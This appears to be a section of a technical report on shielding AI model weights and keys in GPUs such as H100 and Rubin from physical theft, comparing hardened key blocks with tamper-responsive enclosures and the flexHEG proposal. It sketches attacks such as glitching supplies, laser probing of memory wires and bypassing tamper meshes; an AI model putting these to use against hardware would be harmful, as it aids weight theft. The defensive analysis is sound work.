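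### Replacing keys more often

Short-lived keys limit how much recorded traffic a stolen key can decrypt. An H100's PCIe link carries up to 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, so a key that lasts one second could expose most of a GPU's memory contents, while one that lasts a millisecond would expose 64 megabytes.

The damage from a stolen key depends on how the engine gets the next one. If the engine calculates each key from the previous one with a one-way function, a thief can calculate all the later keys but not the earlier ones. If the security processor sends a fresh random key for each interval, a stolen key is useless outside its own interval. The second method is safer but sends more keys over the wires across the die.

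Replacing a memory-encryption key is slower because the GPU has to read everything in memory and encrypt it again. For the H100's 80 gigabytes, this takes about 53 milliseconds at full memory speed. Replacing the key once a minute would use 0.09% of the memory bandwidth, and doing it once a second would use 5%.

Even if the memory key rarely changes, an attacker who extracts it may not be able to use it. Freezing the die and imaging the key with a laser may take hours, and the memory loses its contents soon after the GPU stops refreshing it, so there may be nothing left to decrypt. The attacker would have to record the encrypted data first or keep the memory refreshed.

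### Splitting a key between the two dies

The maker could put half of the secret on each of Rubin's two compute dies. OpenTitan already stores its root key as two shares, though both are on the same die. It encrypts the shares with a key shared by every chip, so an attacker who reverse-engineers one chip learns that key for all of them.

Splitting the key would increase the cost of an attack only modestly. Suppose an attempt to read one die's share succeeds half the time and otherwise ruins the package. The attacker would need two packages on average for an unsplit key and four for a split one. That would raise the cost from about $250,000 to $500,000, a negligible increase for a state with a budget of $1 billion.

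The split is more useful if the two halves never meet. Some signature schemes allow this. In a Schnorr signature, the signer calculates

s = k + e·x

where *x* is the private key, *k* is a fresh random number and *e* depends on the message. If the dies hold *x*₁ and *x*₂, which add up to *x*, each can calculate its own *k*ᵢ + *e*·*x*ᵢ, and the sum of the two results is a valid signature. An attacker who froze one die would find only half the key. The two dies would need a careful protocol for choosing their random numbers, and the widely used ECDSA scheme is harder to split.

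This works for signing attestation reports, which a GPU does rarely. AES has no comparable shortcut, so each engine that encrypts bulk data needs its complete key.

### A separate secure chip

The keys could also go in a separate chip, either on the circuit board or as a chiplet inside the GPU package. Some H100 systems already use a Microchip controller, the CEC1736, as an external root of trust. It checks the FSP's firmware, and the FSP's own start-up code then checks it again. These checks don't require any secret to pass between the two chips.

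Unlike a corner of the GPU die, a secure chiplet could be made on an older process with flash memory and proven smartcard circuits, and it would take no space from the compute dies. It would also suit the copper wire that Miki and colleagues buried in the back of a chip. A chiplet of a few square millimetres is far easier to thin than an 800 mm² die, and it produces so little heat that an insulating film over the wire would do no harm.

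The disadvantage is the new link to the GPU. In 2024, a security researcher read a laptop's disk-encryption key from the wires between its security chip and its processor in less than a minute, using equipment that cost under $10. Wires inside a GPU package are much harder to reach, but researchers have found that the transistors driving such wires are easier to probe than a chip's internal circuits.

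Encrypting the link only partly solves this. The GPU die needs a key to decrypt what the chiplet sends, and an attacker can target that key instead. The chiplet could sign the attestation reports without ever releasing the identity key, but it would still have to verify that it is connected to the genuine GPU. Otherwise, an attacker could remove the chiplet, connect it to a fake GPU and have it sign false measurements. The chiplet would therefore better protect the most valuable key, but the GPU die would still need a small hardened area.

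### Does a thief need the keys?

The case for hardening only the key block is that a stolen identity key could cut the hardware cost of stealing a model from about $18 million to $126,000. A glitch that gets altered firmware past the start-up checks could be just as useful to an attacker, because the GPU might then send out the model's weights through its normal connections. Hardening the key block makes both attacks much harder, for less than 1% of the GPU's price.

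Hardening only the key block may not be enough, because a thief can leave it alone. The H100's attestation report contains 64 measurements of components such as firmware and configuration settings, and a thief could remove the lid without changing any of them. The GPU would still pass attestation, and the owner would send it the weights. The thief could then probe the wires that carry unencrypted data between the compute dies and the memory.

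How serious this is depends on how fast someone could read those wires. Suppose a Rubin GPU holds 50 gigabytes of weights and reads all of them every 3 milliseconds as it generates text, and a thief uses a laser to record its roughly 16,000 data wires one at a time. If a clear recording of each wire takes 1,000 repetitions, reading one GPU would take about 13 hours. If it takes a million, reading one GPU would take a year and a half, and the thief has 72 to read. Nobody has published such an attack on a GPU. The attack would be harder if the wires also carried other data, or if the model used only some of its weights for each word.

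Memory encryption would largely resolve the objection, because data on the wires would be unreadable without a key. The thief would have to attack the encryption engines or read the weights inside the compute dies, which hold only a small part of the model at any moment.

The maker could also add the state of the tamper sensors to the attestation report, so that an owner would refuse to send weights to a GPU with an open package. The key block is the right place to sign that report. But sensors inside a 2 mm² block cannot detect whether someone has removed the lid over the rest of the package, so the maker would need other sensors for that.

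## Would an enclosure around the GPU do the job better?

An enclosure that detects tampering could protect the weights as well as the keys, because an attacker would have to get through it before reaching any part of the GPU with a probe or laser. HSMs have worked this way for decades. But IBM's current HSM card uses at most 23 watts, while a Rubin GPU uses 1,800 or more. A GPU's enclosure would therefore need openings for coolant as well as for power and fast data links. Technicians would also have to open it when something inside broke.

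### How IBM guards a circuit board

According to *Tamper Resistance*, setting an HSM's circuits in epoxy did not protect them for long, because a patient attacker could scrape the epoxy away with a knife and lower a probe onto a chip. In the mid-1980s, IBM wound fine nichrome wire around the board before adding the epoxy, so that cutting a wire would erase the keys. Attackers can get past such wires by slowly sandblasting the epoxy until the wires show, then connecting bypasses around them. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov used acid etching and masking to expose a live, battery-powered chip protected this way.

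IBM's 4758, the leading card of the early 2000s, had a urethane sheet containing four overlapping zigzag conductors. The material around the sheet was chemically similar to it, so an attacker cutting inwards would struggle even to find the conductors. An aluminium shield inside the sheet and a filter on the power supply kept signals from leaking out. Anderson and his students worked on the card from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way to attack its hardware. But they found that a programmer with access to the host computer could make the card leak PINs or keys by sending it a series of valid commands, which an enclosure can't prevent.

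The current card, the 4770, plugs into a server's PCIe slot. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) rates it at level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-2, and gives a sunset date of 21 September 2026. In the card's public security policy, IBM (2023) describes a mild response and a permanent one:

| Condition | Card stays in reset but keeps its keys | Card erases its keys and never works again |
|---|---|---|
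| Low temperature | Below 0 °C | Below −38 °C |
| High temperature | Above 83 °C | Above 90 °C |
| 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| Battery | – | Below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V |
| Hole in the mesh | – | Always |

An abnormally fast change in temperature also triggers the permanent response. The card can clear its battery-backed key memory in less than a millisecond. It doesn't have to erase its flash memory, because the private keys stored in flash are encrypted under keys held in the battery-backed memory. The battery has its own holder card, so a technician can replace the battery without cutting the mesh.

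The low-temperature limit makes the card awkward to ship. IBM gives the −38 °C threshold a tolerance of 3 °C, so some cards could erase themselves at −35 °C. IBM's data sheet allows shipping down to −34 °C and calls for an insulated box with gel packs. A tray of GPUs with the same sensors would need a much bigger insulated box.

The data sheet gives the card's maximum power as 23.44 watts. A Rubin package at its two default settings uses 77 or 98 times as much. If all the heat had to leave through one face of a card this size, across 1 mm of urethane, IBM's 23 watts would make the inside about 10 °C hotter than the outside, while the 1,800 watts of Rubin's lower setting would make it nearly 800 °C hotter. A GPU maker therefore can't just wrap the board as IBM does.

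### Package, board, tray or rack

Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries ranging from a single chip to a data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they need less integration with a particular GPU, and one that fits a standard tray or rack is easier to install. But a larger enclosure has more surface to defend, and an attacker who gets through it reaches more GPUs.

The table assumes a rack with 18 trays, each holding two boards, with two GPUs and a CPU on each board. The last column also assumes that a model is split evenly over the rack's 72 GPUs and that half of all attempts fail and erase what is inside.

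| Boundary | GPUs inside | What it adds to the protected area | Expected attempts to collect the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 1 | Compute dies, memory stacks and the wires between them | 144 |
| Board | 2 | Voltage regulators, the CPU and its memory | 72 |
| Tray | 4 | Network cards and the links between the boards | 36 |
| Rack | 72 | NVLink switches and cables | 2 |

A boundary around the GPU package would leave the CPU outside, where an attacker could record its memory traffic, as in the TEE.fail attack. A boundary around the board or tray would protect both processors. It would also enclose the voltage regulators, so an attacker couldn't attach a glitching circuit next to the GPU. The incoming 50-volt supply would still be accessible, but the regulators and capacitors would smooth out a short disturbance before it reached a die.

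### Meshes, PUF covers and radio

The simplest sensor is a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall, like IBM's. A tray 44 mm high, 440 mm wide and 800 mm deep has about 0.8 m² of surface. Covering it with conductors 1 mm apart would take about 800 metres of conductor, almost as much as a mesh over one GPU die with lines 1 µm apart. A needle half a millimetre thick could slip between the conductors, so the wall would need several overlapping patterns. As with passive meshes on a die, a small change is hard to detect in a very long conductor, so the designer would have to divide the mesh into sections.

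A mesh like IBM's needs a battery whenever the main power is off. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a cover that does not, because the cover itself works as a PUF:

1. At start-up, a circuit inside measures the electrical properties of the cover, which vary randomly from one cover to the next.
2. The circuit turns the measurements into a key and uses it to decrypt the device's secrets.
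3. It then monitors the cover continuously, and deletes the key and the decrypted data if the measurements change.

If someone drills through the cover while the power is off, the next measurement gives the wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted. Unlike an on-die mesh, which repeats on every GPU of the same model, each cover is different, so tracing one does not reveal the key of another. But the circuit has to tolerate small changes caused by temperature and ageing, so it might also tolerate a fine enough hole. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach the registers holding the key without first destroying the PUF.

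Radio sensing monitors the space inside the enclosure. A transmitter sends out radio waves, a receiver records how they reflect and spread, and an object entering the space changes the pattern. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had been tested only with metallic probes. An attacker might try a glass fibre or a plastic tube instead, because either would disturb the waves less. In a GPU tray, fans, moving coolant or a shifted cable could also change the pattern and cause false alarms.

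IBM's certificate shows that a mesh can protect a 23-watt card, but O'Gara and colleagues say that existing anti-tamper methods have not been extensively tested with the high-performance chips used for AI. The case for putting a mesh, PUF cover or radio sensor around a GPU therefore rests mostly on analogy.

### Getting the heat and the data out

One way to cool an enclosed GPU is to put the boundary between the die and the cold plate. The boundary would have to be extremely thin there, for the same reason as the films on the back of a die described earlier. Petrie and Aarne's other options put the cold plate inside the boundary.

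Coolant pipes can then pass through the wall. A tray with four Rubin GPUs and their CPUs might give off 8 kilowatts. If the water warmed by 10 °C, the tray would need about 11 litres a minute, which calls for pipes roughly 11 mm wide inside, wide enough for an endoscope. The pipes lead only to the cold plates, so an attacker would still have to cut a way out of them, but the mesh in the outer wall would not detect that cut. Petrie and Aarne suggest a defensive layer in the pipe that lets only liquid through. For air-cooled machines, they propose metallised foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, with a radio sensor to check the foam's shape.

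A sealed loop avoids the open pipe by circulating coolant inside the enclosure and passing its heat to the building's water through the metal plates of a heat exchanger. About 0.4 m² of typical plate surface would transfer 8 kilowatts at a temperature difference of 5 °C. The GPUs would run about 5 °C hotter unless the building supplied colder water. The loop also needs a pump, which nobody could repair without opening the enclosure.

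Data links are easier to protect because encryption makes a tapped cable much less useful. IBM's card has four PCIe lanes, while an H100 has 16, plus NVLink connections that carry about seven times as much data as those lanes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic would take 11%. Any boundary at the package or further out keeps the memory traffic inside, so the enclosure could replace the 94 AES engines an H100 would need to encrypt it. But anyone who opened the enclosure undetected could read that traffic.

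The cables still need a gap in the mesh. A designer could bring the wires out in a flat cable folded between layers of mesh, which leaves no straight path for a needle. Copper links at these speeds lose signal quality with every extra bend and connector, so this would be harder for NVLink than for a four-lane PCIe card.

### The flexHEG proposal

The most detailed plan for a GPU enclosure comes from work on verifying how AI chips are used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", a combination called flexHEG. The guarantee processor monitors the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip, and it can sign statements such as "this model was trained with less than a certain amount of computation". It could also block uses that break an agreed rule. If someone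 tampers with the enclosure, separate circuits wipe the keys and can disable the chip.

In this plan, the likely attacker is the chip's owner, which may be a company or a government trying to get around an agreement. The owner has the machine for years, along with its manuals and maintenance staff. The design would also be open to inspection so that rival states could trust it, whereas HSM makers publish little about their sensors.

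Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which show an inspector that someone has opened them, from tamper-responsive ones, which automatically erase keys or disable the chip. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking past use, because an owner who wants to appear compliant has to avoid being caught. Promises about future use require a tamper-responsive enclosure, because an owner could decide to break the agreement openly and would not care about a broken seal.

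Someone stealing model weights is in a similar position to the owner who openly breaks an agreement. Finding a broken seal a week later would be too late to save the weights. Tamper evidence would help more if each enclosure regularly sent a signed message that it was intact, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, and the model's owner stopped sending data when a message did not arrive.

They mention an existing flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. It demonstrates part of the monitoring and does not test an enclosure.

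The proposal requires enclosures that withstand even highly motivated states. Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, although they find the cost per device hard to estimate. In April 2025 they counted four products with the top FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any. This is weak evidence that states can't break them, because a state would have no reason to publish a successful attack. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions of flexHEG may have to compromise on security.

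### When a GPU fails inside

IBM's card has no maintenance role, so nobody is supposed to repair the sealed part. Operators can accept that for a single card, but a large GPU cluster has many hardware faults. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, so there were at most about 360 hardware interruptions, or 0.15 per GPU per year. Some of these wouldn't require opening the tray, because a restart fixes the fault or the fault is outside the tray.

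Suppose one in five requires someone to open the enclosure, which is a guess. That is 0.03 openings per GPU per year. Over six years:

- A tray of four GPUs would need 0.7 openings on average, and about half of all trays would never need one.
- A rack of 72 would need 13, and the chance of needing none would be about one in 400,000.

Scrapping a sealed tray whenever one GPU failed would be far too expensive. On average, the other three GPUs would have half their life left, together worth about $190,000 at the rack-share price. Spread over all trays, the loss would be about $34,000 per GPU, or 27% of its price.

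The operator could leave the broken GPU in place. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare GPUs to take over. This suits racks like NVIDIA's, where every GPU connects through central switches. In a grid, a dead chip also disrupts the routes between its neighbours. A sealed rack would have to start with about 86 GPUs to have 72 still working after six years. At $55,000 each, the 14 spares would cost $770,000, or 8% of the rack's price. A failed pump or a coolant leak could still shut down the whole rack.

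A sealed package avoids this problem because nobody repairs a failed GPU package. For a tray, the best approach is probably to let technicians open it under supervision. The enclosure erases its keys, the technician replaces the part, and a trusted party checks the tray, seals it and issues new keys. Giving technicians this access is still risky. *Tamper Resistance* identifies the maintenance engineer as the difficult opponent for early HSMs, because the engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. The guard assigned to watch often could not tell a repair from an attack.

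O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering the sensors with a large battery outside the boundary and a small one inside. If someone removed the large battery, the small one would keep the sensors running long enough for routine maintenance, then trigger the tamper response.

### Enclosures compared with hardened silicon

The table compares a tray enclosure with the small hardened key blocks described earlier. It assumes that each works as designed.

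| Attack | Hardened key blocks | Tray enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Glitching a supply line near the GPU | Detect glitches that reach the block | Keeps the attacker away from the line |
| Measuring power use or radiation | Protect the keys | Shields keys and weights, except for leaks along cables |
| Laser through the back of a die | Protect the keys | Responds before the laser is in place |
| Probing the wires to the memory stacks | No protection | Responds to the opening |
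| Recording the CPU's memory traffic | No protection | Responds to the opening |
| Physical attack after an undetected opening | Still protect the keys | No protection |
| Exploiting a firmware flaw | No protection | No protection |

An enclosure could also be ready sooner. New on-die hardware might need one to four years, and Petrie and Aarne expect older chips to take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for training the most advanced models, assuming that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing as fast as it has. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if chip makers started in January 2027, older chips would stop being useful for that training between late 2030 and late 2034.

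Petrie and Aarne estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure that operators could add to existing data centres would take one to three years, with two to ten person-years of work to adapt existing methods. A full flexHEG system could take two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. They had hoped to see it deployed at scale by 2027. If an enclosure is added later, someone could tamper with the GPU before it is sealed in, whereas circuits on the die are there from the start.

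The cost of an enclosure is harder to estimate. Petrie and Aarne's budget for developing flexHEG is $10–100 million, or $2–21 per GPU across 4.8 million GPUs. If we guess that the sensors and casing cost $2,000 per tray and that each supervised repair adds $5,000, the total would be about $1,400 per GPU, or 1% of its price. That is more than the $820 upper estimate for hardening the key blocks, but much less than the $7,000 or more for spreading sensors across both dies.

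O'Gara et al. and Petrie and Aarne both recommend layering defences, because an enclosure and a hardened chip make each other harder to attack. A focused ion beam works in a vacuum chamber, so an attacker who wants to use one on the GPU has to take the GPU out of the enclosure, which sets off the alarm. An attacker who gets into the enclosure undetected still has to defeat the sensors around the keys, in a cramped space and without triggering the enclosure's sensors.

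The key block also needs to report the enclosure's state during attestation. It should check that it is connected to the right enclosure, or a thief could move a genuine GPU to an unprotected tray. O'Gara and colleagues call this kind of check component pairing. If a single alarm wire connected the two, an attacker could cut it through one small hole in the right place. It would be safer for the enclosure to send constantly changing signed messages and for their absence to trigger erasure.
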